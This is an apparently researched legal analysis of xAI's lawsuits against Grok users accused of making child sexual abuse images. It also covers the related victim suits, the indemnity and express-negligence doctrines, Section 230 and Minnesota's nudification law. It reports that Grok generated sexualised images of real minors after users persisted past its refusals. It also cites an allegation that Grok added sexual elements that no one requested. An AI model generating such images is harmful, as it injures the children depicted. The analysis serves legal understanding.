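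### Over 100 charges or over 200?

In late August, Prime cited Politico as reporting more than 100 criminal charges. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material*, an AI-generated incident page, lists more than 200. The two figures seem to come from different stages of the case.

Bloodworth faced 101 counts at his arrest, 100 for possessing CSAM and one for possessing a controlled substance. By July 22, local media were reporting more than 200 counts, now including unlawful creation of deepfakes, according to ThreatCluster. Politico's figure was therefore true but probably out of date, unless prosecutors had dropped many charges in between, which no report mentions. The charging document would give the exact total.

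The count may have doubled because prosecutors charged him twice for many of the same files, once for possessing them and once for making them. That is only a guess, but it would fit the numbers.

ThreatCluster traces the charges to a new Arkansas law against using AI to make pornographic content without consent. The closest match is Act 827, the Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), which took effect on August 5, 2025, and covers both making and sharing such material. Recording Law's *Arkansas deepfake laws* lists a first offense as a misdemeanor with up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, and a repeat offense as a felony with up to six years in prison. If the added counts fall under this law and the court treats them as first offenses, they would increase Bloodworth's possible sentence by much less than the jump from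 100 to 200 suggests.

Two summaries of the case go further than the reported charges. The OECD page says that all of the 200-odd charges are for generating CSAM with Grok, but at least 100 of the original counts were for possession and one concerned drugs. The AI Incident Database says Bloodworth allegedly made and spread the images. Local media described charges for possession and creation but not distribution, so it is unclear whether prosecutors accuse him of sharing anything.

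Bloodworth pleaded not guilty at his arraignment on July 20. By then he was out of jail on bond, under strict conditions.

### What the families allege

On July 16, Potts Law Firm sought clients by announcing that it was looking into claims for damages on behalf of affected families. A week later, it announced the first lawsuit, which a child's parents had filed on her behalf, under pseudonyms, in federal court in Little Rock. The case (4:26-CV-750) went to Judge Lee Rudofsky.

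The parents say someone used real photographs of their daughter to make sexual images of her, and that xAI's technology helped create them. They want damages for severe emotional distress, violations of privacy and other harms. Potts Law Firm also points to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which it says allow raunchy images or voice responses without safety filters.

Those modes may help the family show that xAI wanted Grok to be sexually permissive. But the firm doesn't claim in its announcement that Bloodworth used either one. To win damages, the parents will probably have to connect xAI's choices to the pictures of their daughter. A permissive feature that wasn't used to make those pictures would be weaker evidence.

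Potts Law Firm announced a second suit on July 30 and a fourth on August 14, so it must have filed the third between those dates. The fourth family sued on behalf of a 16-year-old boy, the first male plaintiff in these suits. Their case (5:26-cv-5204) is in the Western District of Arkansas, which includes Bentonville. The firm says that the companies failed to build meaningful safeguards and should be held responsible for the resulting harm.

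The August 14 announcement names neither Bloodworth nor Bentonville, so linking the fourth case to his alleged images is an inference. The link is very likely, since the case comes from the same firm and the boy's parent sues as "Jane Roe 4", which continues the numbering of the earlier cases.

The first and fourth families each sued X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp., the company behind the social network. Neither sued Bloodworth. The obvious reason is that a photographer paying for a criminal defense could cover only a small part of a large award.

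There may be a procedural reason too. A federal court can usually hear a case based only on state law if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant. If the families rely on Arkansas law, adding an Arkansas photographer could have kept them out of federal court. They could still sue him separately, and Act 827 gives victims a right to bring a civil claim.

Bloodworth's work also helps explain why four families had sued within only about nine weeks of his arrest. His alleged victims were largely children whose parents had hired him, so the parents knew that he had their pictures, and the police were asking them to get in touch. Harwood also allegedly altered photographs of numerous people, but they may not know it.

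### What xAI demands from Bloodworth

xAI sued Bloodworth about two weeks after it sued Harwood, which puts the filing at around July 28. Prime's summary attributes the same claims and the same demand for "all reasonable expenses" to both suits, so xAI probably reused much of the first complaint.

Prime and gen-ai.news, which summarized PetaPixel's article of August 24, do not name the court. Texas is the most likely place, because xAI sued both Harwood and Ashley St. Clair there and says its terms require it.

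The two men's cases compare as follows:

| | Harwood, South Carolina | Bloodworth, Arkansas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | February 26 | June 10 |
| xAI's suit | July 14 | Around July 28 |
| Time from arrest to suit | About four and a half months | About seven weeks |
| Main claim | Breach of xAI's terms | Breach of terms |
| Defense costs | Reasonable expenses of any suit by a victim | The same |
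| Known suits against xAI over his alleged images | None | One before xAI sued, probably four by August 14 |

xAI's accusations against Bloodworth may differ from those against Harwood. xAI accuses Harwood of using false identities and persisting after refusals, but neither Prime nor gen-ai.news reports that it accuses Bloodworth of either. gen-ai.news stresses that Bloodworth had access to the children's photographs through his work, and says xAI argues that he bears "full legal responsibility" for what he allegedly made.

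If that summary is accurate, xAI is claiming more than its contract entitles it to. The families, like the cyclist in the van example, never agreed to the indemnity clause, so a court could order Bloodworth to reimburse xAI and still find xAI liable to the families.

The demand could also include X Corp.'s legal costs, because the families sued that company too, and the clause Techdirt quotes from the South Carolina complaint covers xAI's affiliates.

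gen-ai.news called xAI's approach "preemptive litigation", which is a better description of the South Carolina suit. By the time xAI sued Bloodworth, police had arrested him, he had pleaded not guilty, and a family was already in court.

### Why it matters who sued first

The exact date of xAI's suit is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the first family sued before xAI did. The family had sued by July 23, when its lawyers announced the case. A filing by xAI two weeks after July 14 would have come about five days later. In the meantime, according to the AI Incident Database, the family's lawyer told 40/29, a local television station, that he planned to file more suits the following week.

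The family's suit may well have prompted xAI's, since xAI moved against Bloodworth much faster than against Harwood. But the company could also have been preparing the case for weeks. Potts Law Firm had been publicly looking for clients since July 16, and xAI had a complaint from two days earlier that it could adapt.

Once the family had sued, xAI could point to actual legal costs. These were probably still small in late July. A company normally has at least three weeks to respond to a federal complaint after receiving it, so xAI's lawyers may have done only a few days' work. The costs would have grown as they prepared a response, gathered records from Bloodworth's account and dealt with the later cases. The four suits are also in at least two federal districts, so xAI may have to make some of the same arguments more than once.

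A court can therefore consider a demand tied to a specific lawsuit, while in Harwood's case O'Connor can consider only a possible future one. This makes xAI's claim stronger on timing than in Harwood's case, but a judge would still have to decide whether the demand was ready for a ruling and whether the clause was enforceable.

The same fact gives Bloodworth an argument against paying for xAI's own design decisions, because he can point to families who say the company failed to build proper safeguards. Harwood can make that objection only in theory. xAI can answer that the families would have had no reason to sue if Bloodworth had not made the images.

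The order would matter less if xAI turned out to have filed a few days before the family. xAI could have asked the court to let it add the family's suit and the three that followed to its complaint.

xAI did not need a separate lawsuit to ask Bloodworth for this money. Federal rules let a company that someone has sued bring in another person who may have to reimburse it. xAI could have tried to do that in Little Rock, and one judge would then have heard about the family's injuries, the company's conduct and Bloodworth's. By filing its own suit, xAI got to choose the court. If it chose Texas, a judge there will decide who pays for the defense of cases that Arkansas judges are hearing.

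### The cases since August

As of early December, there were no reports of a trial, plea deal or conviction. Bloodworth was still denying the charges when Politico wrote about him at the end of August, and he is presumed innocent.

There is also no report of a ruling in xAI's suit against him, or of his response. If xAI filed in federal court around July 28, the usual 90 days for delivering the complaint ran out around October 26. Like Harwood, he has a strong reason to ask for a pause.

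The four families' cases appear to be at an early stage. Potts Law Firm said in August that it was talking to other families and expected to take further legal action, but the latest reported filing is the one it announced on August 14. The Arkansas children may fall within the nationwide class that the Tennessee teenagers want to represent in San Jose. If the judge there approves that class, the Arkansas families would probably have to choose between joining it and continuing on their own.

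xAI may ask the Arkansas judges to wait until the criminal case is over. Judge Pitts's refusal to do so in San Jose doesn't bind them. A pause would also slow the growth of the bill that xAI wants Bloodworth to pay.

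## Can xAI's terms of service make a user pay?

xAI's terms of service probably can't make a user pay, at least for most of the lawsuits the company is facing now. As written, the indemnity clause covers almost any claim connected with what a person does with Grok. But xAI chose Texas law for its contract, and in Texas a company can recover the cost of a negligence claim against itself only if the contract expressly provides for it, which xAI's doesn't. The company would also have to show that the two men agreed to its terms, and two federal judges in California have found that other Grok users did not. Even if xAI won completely, it would probably collect only a small part of the money.

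### What the clause covers

Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on April 10, a user must cover claims, damages and legal fees "arising from or related to your use of the Service and Output". Output is whatever Grok produces, so the clause applies to an image even though xAI's own software made it. It also applies to anything the user uploads and any breach of the terms.

Clauses like this are common. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *User Indemnification Obligation To xAI* that 225 of 343 platforms, about two thirds, have them.

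xAI's version is lopsided, though. It puts no limit on what a user might owe the company, while xAI limits what it might owe a user to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. A lawyer for either man could cite that gap as a sign that the contract is too unfair to enforce. The company also doesn't ask this of everyone: in the version dated June 9, 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* exempted consumers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland from the indemnity clause altogether.

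### Which version each man accepted

xAI alleges that Harwood used his accounts from December 2025 to February 2026. The terms in force then were probably those of early November 2025, which replaced the June version, as Zhu (2025) reported in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*. If the April 22 date for the Arkansas incident is right, the April 2026 terms had been in force for 12 days when Bloodworth allegedly made the images. Either man may have opened an account earlier, under an older version. xAI would then have to rely on its rule that anyone who keeps using Grok accepts the new terms.

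The October 2026 version came too late to matter for the alleged conduct, since police had arrested both men months before.

The indemnity clause that xAI quotes in the South Carolina complaint, as reproduced by Techdirt, does not match the one in the June 2025 and April 2026 terms, which is worded identically in both. The quoted clause has four lettered parts and specifically mentions "harm caused by content you generate or distribute". xAI may have used that wording only in the November terms and then gone back to the old one, or it may have quoted the wrong document. Both texts are broad, so the difference may not change the result. But a company that sues on a contract has to prove what the other person agreed to, and Harwood's lawyer could easily raise this if the quotation turned out to be wrong.

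Bloodworth may have a simpler objection, because xAI's terms don't cover using Grok inside X. Reports of his case mention a Grok account but don't make clear whether he opened it with xAI. If he used Grok only through X, xAI would need to show that a different contract requires him to indemnify it.

The June 2025 and April 2026 versions both specify Texas law. Texas courts usually respect such a choice, unless it would override an important policy of another state with a much stronger interest in the dispute. South Carolina or Arkansas law could apply under that exception, but Texas law is the natural starting point, and xAI could hardly object to it, having chosen it.

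### Did the two men have notice of the terms?

Grok's sign-up page uses what lawyers call a sign-in wrap, a line of text with a link to the terms, which the user accepts by continuing rather than by ticking a box. Under California law, such a contract can bind a user who hasn't read it if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user then does something that shows agreement, such as clicking a button. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated that test in August.

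Grok's sign-up page has now twice failed the legal test for giving users notice of the terms. The earlier ruling came on August 13 in Skaggs v. X.AI, a privacy case. The page had four sign-up buttons on a black background. Below them were a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, then gray text about the terms at the very bottom. Judge Beth Labson Freeman reasoned that a new user would reach the line for existing users, see that it did not apply, and stop reading. xAI called the notice "a prominent banner", but she replied that calling it that "does not make it so", according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

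She also looked at the chat screen, where a notice told users that they accepted the terms by messaging Grok. The notice was at the bottom of the page, far below the text box, and its links were not underlined, so messaging Grok did not create a contract either. This matters for Harwood and Bloodworth because it weakens the argument that a user agrees to the terms again with every request.

The second ruling concerned SuperGrok, a $30-a-month version of Grok. Devin Rose opened a free account in March 2025, subscribed that July, and later sued over automatic renewals. The proposed class action could involve $100 million in claims, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026). xAI asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration, which its terms required. Judge Noël Wise refused on October 22. She adopted Freeman's reasoning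 about the identical sign-up page and added that once Rose chose to sign up by email, he "had no reason to continue reading", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

Wise found that Rose lacked notice of the terms as a whole, so the arbitration clause did not bind Rose. She did not rule on the indemnity clause or on whether xAI's billing was lawful. If a Texas judge found that Harwood also lacked notice of the terms when he signed up, the indemnity clause would not bind him. xAI's claim that he breached the contract would also fail, leaving very little of its lawsuit.

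That judge is free to disagree, because neither ruling binds a court in Texas. Both applied California law and came early in cases that are still going on. Texas courts also ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms, but the answer often depends on small details of the page. *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), an article by the law firm Proskauer, describes two federal appeals courts that reached opposite results this year. In another case it covers, a Pennsylvania judge held some users of an app to its terms but not another user, who had seen only an older screen.

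xAI can also point to rulings in favor of its sister company. In November 2025 a court enforced X's terms against a father who had signed up through his Google account, as Eric Goldman's blog reported in *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025). Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, noted that the father had no lawyer. The page was different as well. According to PPC Land, X had put blue links between the buttons, while Grok's were white on black at the bottom. In two of the other cases xAI cited, the people suing had conceded that they saw the terms.

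xAI's best argument is that Harwood knew about the terms whatever the page looked like. The company alleges that he opened more than one account, so he would have seen the sign-up page more than once. It also alleges that he broke the rules "[d]espite expressly agreeing" to them, in a passage quoted in Al Jazeera's *xAI sues user for exploiting AI tool to sexualise minors*. And it says that Grok repeatedly refused his requests.

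He could have learned from the refusals that xAI prohibited what he was allegedly doing, but not that he had promised to pay the company's lawyers. A record of him clicking to accept the terms would be much better evidence that he agreed to them. According to KQED, xAI says it has similar records for three of the people suing it in San Jose, who each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms. No report mentions such a record for Harwood or Bloodworth.

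If xAI has to rely on an updated version of its terms, the way it changes them could also be a problem, because it promises only to change the date at the top of the page. On August 11 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rent-payment website's arbitration clause because the company could rewrite its terms without telling anyone. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called language of that kind "a toxic provision for the entire TOS" and compared the case to Harris v. Blockbuster, a 2009 decision from the same federal district in Texas where xAI sued Harwood. Both decisions were about arbitration, so it is uncertain how far they would help a user escape an indemnity clause.

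If Harwood defaulted, though, his agreement to the terms would probably count as admitted.

### Can a court rule before there is a bill?

None of the people Harwood allegedly depicted are known to have sued xAI, so xAI's demand for defense costs may not be "ripe," meaning definite enough for a court to decide.

xAI can cite Maryland Casualty v. Pacific Coal & Oil, a US Supreme Court case from 1941. An insurer wanted a ruling that it did not have to cover a customer after a road accident. The court allowed the case to go ahead even though the injured man had not yet won anything. xAI could argue that it is in a similar position and needs to know now who will pay. But the injured man in that case had already sued. That makes it a good precedent for xAI in the Arkansas case, where families have sued, and a poor one in South Carolina.

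Texas contract law supports the same conclusion. In Ingersoll-Rand v. Valero Energy (1999), the Texas Supreme Court explained that a claim for indemnity against liability normally arises only once the liability is fixed.

xAI's own contract gives it a better reason for suing early. Under the April 2026 terms, both sides have two years from the events behind a dispute to bring a claim under state law. The June 2025 version also had a two-year limit. Victims suing under Masha's Law have no deadline, so if the two years started when Harwood allegedly made the images, xAI could lose its right to repayment before it knew that it needed it.

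Harwood could answer that xAI's two years would start with the victim's lawsuit. A judge may also have little sympathy for xAI if the time limit hurts its case, since xAI wrote it. O'Connor would most likely postpone or dismiss the demand for defense costs and let the rest of the case continue, because the alleged breach has already happened.

In Bloodworth's case, a court could rule on defense costs now and leave any damages for later. But an early ruling might not favor xAI because of how Texas treats claims about a company's own fault.

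### Can xAI pass on the cost of its own fault?

This is the hardest problem for xAI. Three decisions of the Texas Supreme Court deal with it, all of them about businesses.

In **Ethyl v. Daniel Construction** (1987), Ethyl had hired Daniel for construction work, and one of Daniel's employees was injured and sued Ethyl. Ethyl asked Daniel to cover the cost under their contract, but the court refused. Under what became known as the express negligence rule, a company that wants someone else to pay for its own negligence must say so in specific terms in the written contract. The court adopted the rule because companies kept writing clauses that were meant to make the other side pay for their negligence but were vague enough to hide it.

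The rule also applies when both sides are at fault. So xAI couldn't avoid it by accepting, say, 30% of the blame and asking the user for the other 70%. The contract would have to provide for that kind of split expressly.

**Dresser v. Page Petroleum (1993)** was a dispute about work on a well. The contract terms were on the back of a form, without headings and in the same type as everything around them. The court held that a clause that shifts the cost of a company's own negligence must be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to notice it. Capital letters, a heading or a contrasting color can help. The clause doesn't have to be conspicuous if the other party actually knew about it.

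In **Fisk Electric v. Constructors** (1994), an employee of Fisk, an electrical subcontractor, sued the general contractor for negligence, and the general contractor wanted Fisk to pay for its defense. The court held that if a contract does not meet the express negligence rule, a company cannot use it to recover the cost of defending a negligence claim either. This is true even if the company was not negligent, because the rule depends on what the injured person alleged.

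The Fisk decision is especially bad for xAI because the company is asking for defense costs. Neither the known versions of its clause nor the text quoted in the complaint mentions negligence by xAI. The words "any and all claims" don't solve the problem, because in Singleton v. Crown Central Petroleum (1987) the Texas court rejected a clause that covered any and all claims except those caused by the owner's sole negligence. xAI's phrase about the fullest extent of the law wouldn't help much either, since it lacks the specific words the rule requires.

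The clause may also fail the Dresser test. In the April 2026 terms, it has its own heading, "Indemnity", which counts in xAI's favor. But its text is in ordinary type, while xAI put the sections immediately before and after it in capitals. xAI probably had this test in mind when it called the clause "clear and conspicuous" in the complaint.

The express negligence rule would cover claims in most of the victim suits. The plaintiffs in the Tennessee case allege negligence and defective design, and the Arkansas families' lawyers say that the companies failed to build meaningful safeguards. The Texas court extended the rule to strict liability in another 1994 case, so it would probably cover a claim that Grok was defective even if the claim didn't accuse anyone of carelessness.

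#### Consumers and deliberate crimes

xAI could argue that these cases were about accidents at work between companies that had negotiated a contract, and that a man who deliberately abused children's photographs deserves no such protection. The part about companies is weak. In Storage & Processors v. Reyes (2004), the Texas Supreme Court applied the same notice requirements to a form signed by an ordinary employee. Texas appeals courts have applied them to gym waivers as well. It would be strange to give a consumer less protection than a construction company with its own lawyers.

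The argument about deliberate crimes is better. None of the three cases involved a person who had intentionally caused the harm, and a judge may find it hard to accept that such a person owes nothing. But the rule concerns the fault of the company seeking payment, and a family that sues xAI over weak safeguards is suing over xAI's own conduct. The contract also still lacks the necessary wording, even if the user committed a crime.

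xAI would do better if a claim had nothing to do with its own fault. Suppose a woman sued xAI only because the company owned the software with which a user made a picture of her, and did not allege that xAI had been careless or that Grok was defective. The express negligence rule would not apply, and xAI would have a good case for repayment. In a lawsuit with several kinds of claim, xAI would have to separate its legal costs and ask only for the part that the rule allowed. That could be difficult, since the same lawyers usually work on all the claims at once.

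The company could also seek the same legal bills as damages for breach of contract, without using the indemnity clause. Texas courts have disagreed on whether the cost of one lawsuit can be recovered as damages in another. A judge might also see such a claim as an attempt to avoid Fisk.

#### Claims that xAI acted knowingly

Some victims accuse xAI of more than negligence. Lieff Cabraser (2026) alleges that the company "knowingly designed, marketed, and profited from" a tool that could make CSAM. The woman who sued in January made a similar claim.

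If a victim proved this, xAI would have very little chance of passing the damages on to a user. In Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority (2014), the Texas court refused to let a port use a contract clause to avoid paying for its own deliberate wrongdoing. That clause limited the port's liability rather than shifting the cost to someone else, but the reasoning fits indemnity well, because a company that could always make a customer pay would have less reason to avoid wrongdoing.

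The law is less clear if xAI defeats such a claim or settles it without admitting anything. xAI would argue that it did nothing deliberate and only wants its costs back. The user would reply that, under Fisk, the allegation determines whether xAI can recover them. A court would have to extend Fisk, which was about negligence, but it would be odd for a vague clause to cover accusations of deliberate wrongdoing and not accusations of carelessness.

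A default by Harwood wouldn't settle these questions, because the contract still wouldn't mention negligence. But O'Connor might overlook the point if nobody raised it.

### How much could xAI collect?

This example and its numbers are invented. A family sues xAI over images that a user made of their child. xAI spends $400,000 on its defense and then settles for $1 million. The user has $150,000.

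| What the court decides | User owes xAI | xAI collects | xAI's remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause holds in full | $1,400,000 | $150,000 | $1,250,000 |
| The clause covers defense costs only | $400,000 | $150,000 | $1,250,000 |
| The clause fails for negligence, and a quarter of the cost comes from other claims | $350,000 | $150,000 | $1,250,000 |
| The clause fails for negligence, and all of the claims are of that kind | $0 | $0 | $1,400,000 |

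xAI collects the same amount in all but the last case, because the user runs out of money long before he has paid. The clause would only need to cover about 11% of the cost for xAI to take everything he has. It follows that xAI doesn't gain much financially from winning the broadest reading of its clause. The user does have a great deal to lose from it, since a larger debt could follow him for longer.

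Even $150,000 is probably more than xAI could collect. State law usually protects some property from creditors, often including part of the value of a home, and the user may spend much of the rest on his criminal defense. Home insurance usually doesn't cover deliberate harm. xAI also has to pay its own lawyers to sue him. If the lawsuit cost $150,000 and he didn't have to repay that, xAI would gain nothing even if it collected the full $150,000.

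The settlement complicates xAI's claim because, in Texas, a company that settles and then asks for the money back generally has to show that it faced real liability and that the amount was reasonable. xAI would have to explain why it might have lost to the family. The obvious explanation is that a jury might have found its safeguards inadequate, and the clause doesn't clearly cover that kind of fault.

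After the $150,000 is gone, the user would still owe $1.25 million if a court enforced the clause in full. xAI could try to collect from his future income, and creditors can often renew a judgment for many years. At 4% interest, the debt would grow by $50,000 a year, which a man in prison or recently released is unlikely to be able to pay.

### Would bankruptcy cancel the debt?

Bankruptcy normally cancels a debt that comes from a contract, but two of the exceptions could help xAI. The first covers debts that result from a "willful and malicious injury" to another person. The user would argue that he owes xAI money because of a contract, while xAI would argue that the debt exists only because he deliberately hurt a child. The second covers debts for money or services obtained by fraud. xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false identities, which could be relevant, but the company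 would have to show that the debt resulted from the deception.

To use either exception, xAI would have to ask the bankruptcy court for a ruling, usually within a few months, and prove that the exception applies. It would have a reasonable chance on the injury exception if the evidence showed that the user had acted deliberately. The victims would have a better chance, because the user injured them directly. An ordinary liquidation bankruptcy also doesn't cancel restitution that a criminal court has ordered.

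### Would xAI compete with the victims?

The people in the images can sue the user as well as xAI. If Masha's Law covers what he did, each victim can claim $150,000 from him, plus lawyers' fees, without proving a specific loss. One such award would use up all the money in the example.

Suppose a second family, which has received nothing from xAI, wins $1 million from the same user. He now owes xAI $1.4 million and the family $1 million. If they shared his $150,000 in proportion to those debts, xAI would get $87,500 and the family $62,500. Without xAI's claim, the family could have received all $150,000.

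Outside bankruptcy, creditors don't necessarily share the user's property. The first to get a judgment and enforce it against that property is often paid first, which favors a company that sues early and has experienced lawyers. A family still waiting for a criminal trial to end could find little left.

Bankruptcy law gives victims some protection. If xAI and the user both owe money to the same victim, xAI generally can't collect reimbursement for that debt until the victim has received full payment. Its claim for damages it hasn't paid yet would usually fail altogether. But these rules protect a victim only against reimbursement for that victim's own claim, so they wouldn't put the second family ahead of xAI's bill from the first family's lawsuit. How the rules treat defense costs is less certain.

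xAI could remove the conflict by agreeing to collect nothing until every victim had been paid. No report of either lawsuit mentions such an offer.

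## How could suing users help or hurt xAI in its other cases?

Suing users probably helps xAI more by giving it an argument than by bringing in money, and the argument is legally weaker than it looks. A win against Harwood or Bloodworth wouldn't bind the people in the pictures, and xAI can already blame users in the victims' suits without suing those users. In Minnesota, where xAI is challenging a state law, both sides have used its suit against a user in their arguments.

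### Who makes the picture?

In the user suits, xAI treats Grok as a neutral tool, like a camera, and holds whoever prompts it responsible for the result. It doesn't deny that Grok can make illegal images, but it blames Harwood for getting past Grok's refusals. This shifts responsibility "from the system to the person at the keyboard", as Stanciuc put it. xAI calls Harwood's alleged conduct a "calculated scheme to weaponize" Grok, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch.

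Lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers take the opposite view. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues, 2026) calls each image "the model's own creation". An image generator typically starts with visual static and refines it, step by step, into a picture. The user writes the request but controls none of those steps, so on this account Grok makes the image and the user only orders it.

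The lawyers also list safeguards they consider standard in the industry: removing sexual material from training images, paying outsiders to look for weaknesses, screening users' requests, and checking each picture before anyone sees it. Martin and colleagues argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults can't be prevented from making them of children, so developers have to block both. They accuse xAI of defective design under both strict liability (Grok was unsafe, however careful xAI had been) and negligence (xAI was careless).

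The Tennessee plaintiffs rely on California law, under which they could win by showing that Grok's design caused their injuries, unless xAI then proved that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Texas law is harder for plaintiffs, who have to prove that a safer design was available. xAI may also argue that software isn't a "product", though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed.

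The refusals that xAI describes could help either side. They show that Grok had safeguards, but a filter that fails after enough attempts is arguably defective. If Grok refused the same person many times, xAI could also have locked his account after the first few refusals. Manufacturers generally have to guard against foreseeable misuse, and after 73,604 reports to NCMEC in about six months, xAI can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee this kind of misuse.

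### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. If users alone created Grok's images, xAI could claim the same protection.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped to create, even in part. St. Clair argued in her January complaint that Grok's output is xAI's own creation and that the law therefore doesn't apply. The Tennessee case could also test the law's limits, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of* (Miller, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers Grok's images.

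In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between a site that offers neutral tools, such as a blank search box, and one that contributes to what makes the content illegal. Grok seems closer to the second kind, because the user supplies an ordinary photograph and a request, and the software produces the sexual image. If Asato is right that Grok added elements to her video that no user had requested, xAI would find it even harder to call the user the sole author.

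Plaintiffs may be able to avoid the question by suing over design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, because they challenged the company's own product, not anything a user had published. That precedent binds the judges in San Jose.

### Would a win against a user bind the victims?

A ruling in xAI's suit against Harwood would not bind the people he allegedly depicted, because an American judgment generally binds only those who took part in the case. The Supreme Court allowed some exceptions in Taylor v. Sturgell (2008), for example for people who agreed to be bound or whom a class action properly represented. None fits here, since nobody in the suit represents the people in the pictures. Even if Judge O'Connor ruled that Harwood was entirely to blame, a woman in one of the pictures could still sue xAI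 and ask a jury to find the opposite.

An early win can't guarantee that xAI isn't liable for what users made, although Ars Technica wrote that xAI seemed to hope it would. At most, another judge might find O'Connor's reasoning persuasive. A default judgment would help even less, since it usually doesn't settle any issue for later cases.

A loss could be more dangerous for xAI. Because xAI is a party to these suits, victims might be able to hold it to findings that it had a full chance to contest, a possibility the Supreme Court recognized in Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979). If Harwood fought the case and O'Connor found that xAI's poor safeguards had caused its losses, victims elsewhere could argue that xAI had no right to contest that finding again. The risk is fairly small, because the finding would have to be essential to the judgment, and a judge can decide most of a contract case without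 assessing Grok's safeguards.

A user's criminal conviction would be more useful to xAI than a civil win. Federal evidence rules often let a company use a felony conviction to prove the facts behind it, even against someone who had no part in the criminal trial. xAI doesn't have to sue anyone to use a conviction this way, and a conviction wouldn't show that Grok was well designed.

### How could a jury divide the blame?

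xAI could save much more by blaming the user inside the victims' own lawsuits. In many states, a jury can assign each wrongdoer a percentage of the fault, often including someone whom the plaintiff hasn't sued. If xAI has to pay only its own percentage, a user with no money reduces its bill as much as a rich one.

States differ on how much each defendant must pay when several are at fault. Arkansas generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Texas does too, but a defendant that is more than 50% at fault may have to pay the full amount. In California, a defendant may have to cover all of the victim's financial losses, but normally pays only its own share of the compensation for distress.

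In another invented example, a family wins $1 million, of which $200,000 is for therapy and other expenses and $800,000 is for distress. The user pays nothing.

| State law | xAI pays if it is 30% at fault | xAI pays if it is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Texas | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California | $440,000 | $680,000 |

If the jury put 70% of the blame on the user, xAI would save between $560,000 and $700,000. That is about four times what it could collect from the user in the earlier example, who had $150,000.

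Dividing the fault between xAI and the user would also weaken xAI's demand for indemnity. After a court subtracts the user's share, xAI mostly owes money for its own fault, and the express negligence rule makes it hard to make the user pay for that.

xAI can't count on a division in every case. California doesn't let a defendant that deliberately caused harm reduce what it owes for distress by pointing to others, and the Tennessee plaintiffs accuse xAI of inflicting emotional distress intentionally as well as negligently. Masha's Law doesn't say how to split its fixed damages between wrongdoers.

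xAI could go further and argue that the user's crime was the only real cause of the harm. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but not usually when the crime was the very danger that the defendant should have guarded against.

### How xAI used the Harwood suit in Minnesota

On July 27, 13 days after suing Harwood, xAI asked a federal court to strike down Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools. Most deepfake laws penalize the people who use the tools (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). Minnesota's law instead puts the responsibility on the companies that provide them.

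The law prohibits the owners of websites, apps and software from letting people use AI to add an intimate body part that the original picture of an identifiable person didn't show. It applies only if the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belonged to the person pictured. A company can face a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it prohibited the image and didn't know that anyone had made it.

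xAI accepts that Minnesota may ban the distribution of fake nude images made without consent. It argues that this law goes much further and violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The ban has no exception for consent, so it could punish xAI for letting an adult alter a picture of herself. The definition of an intimate part includes areas that people often show in public. There is also no safe harbor, meaning protection for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

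xAI used the Harwood suit to support the last point. According to Ars Technica, it presented the suit as proof that it was already doing everything in its power to punish bad actors and so deserved a safe harbor. One new lawsuit is thin evidence of that. xAI's suspensions and reports are better evidence of effort, but they mostly come after someone has made or tried to make an image. "The repercussions only happen after the fact," Janine Kimble, a lawyer for the state, told the judge, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reported.

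The state then used xAI's enforcement record against it. In its brief of August 14, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it made three arguments that bear on the user suits:

- **xAI can't speak for its users.** A company that wants to defend its customers' free-speech rights needs interests that match theirs. Minnesota replied that xAI had sued its own users over nudification, so their interests were opposed. That is a good answer if the users in question make sexual images of other people. It is weaker for someone who wants a picture of a politician without a shirt, because xAI hasn't sued anyone over that.
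- **A tool isn't speech.** xAI's papers call Grok's image generator a "tool" and its output "images and videos that users create". Minnesota argued that the law therefore regulates what a piece of technology can do, and that courts should review it less strictly than a limit on speech. The description that helps xAI avoid blame for the images thus makes it harder to claim constitutional protection for the software.
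- **The numbers show how large the problem is.** xAI cited more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC as a sign of diligence. Minnesota cited them as proof that existing laws and xAI's own rules hadn't stopped the abuse.

The state also said xAI had admitted that it could switch off the relevant editing feature selectively. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by early September. This could matter in the victim suits, where plaintiffs may have to show that a safer design was possible. Federal rules generally don't let them use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, but if xAI denies that the change was feasible, they can use the fix to show that it was.

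#### The Justice Department and the rulings so far

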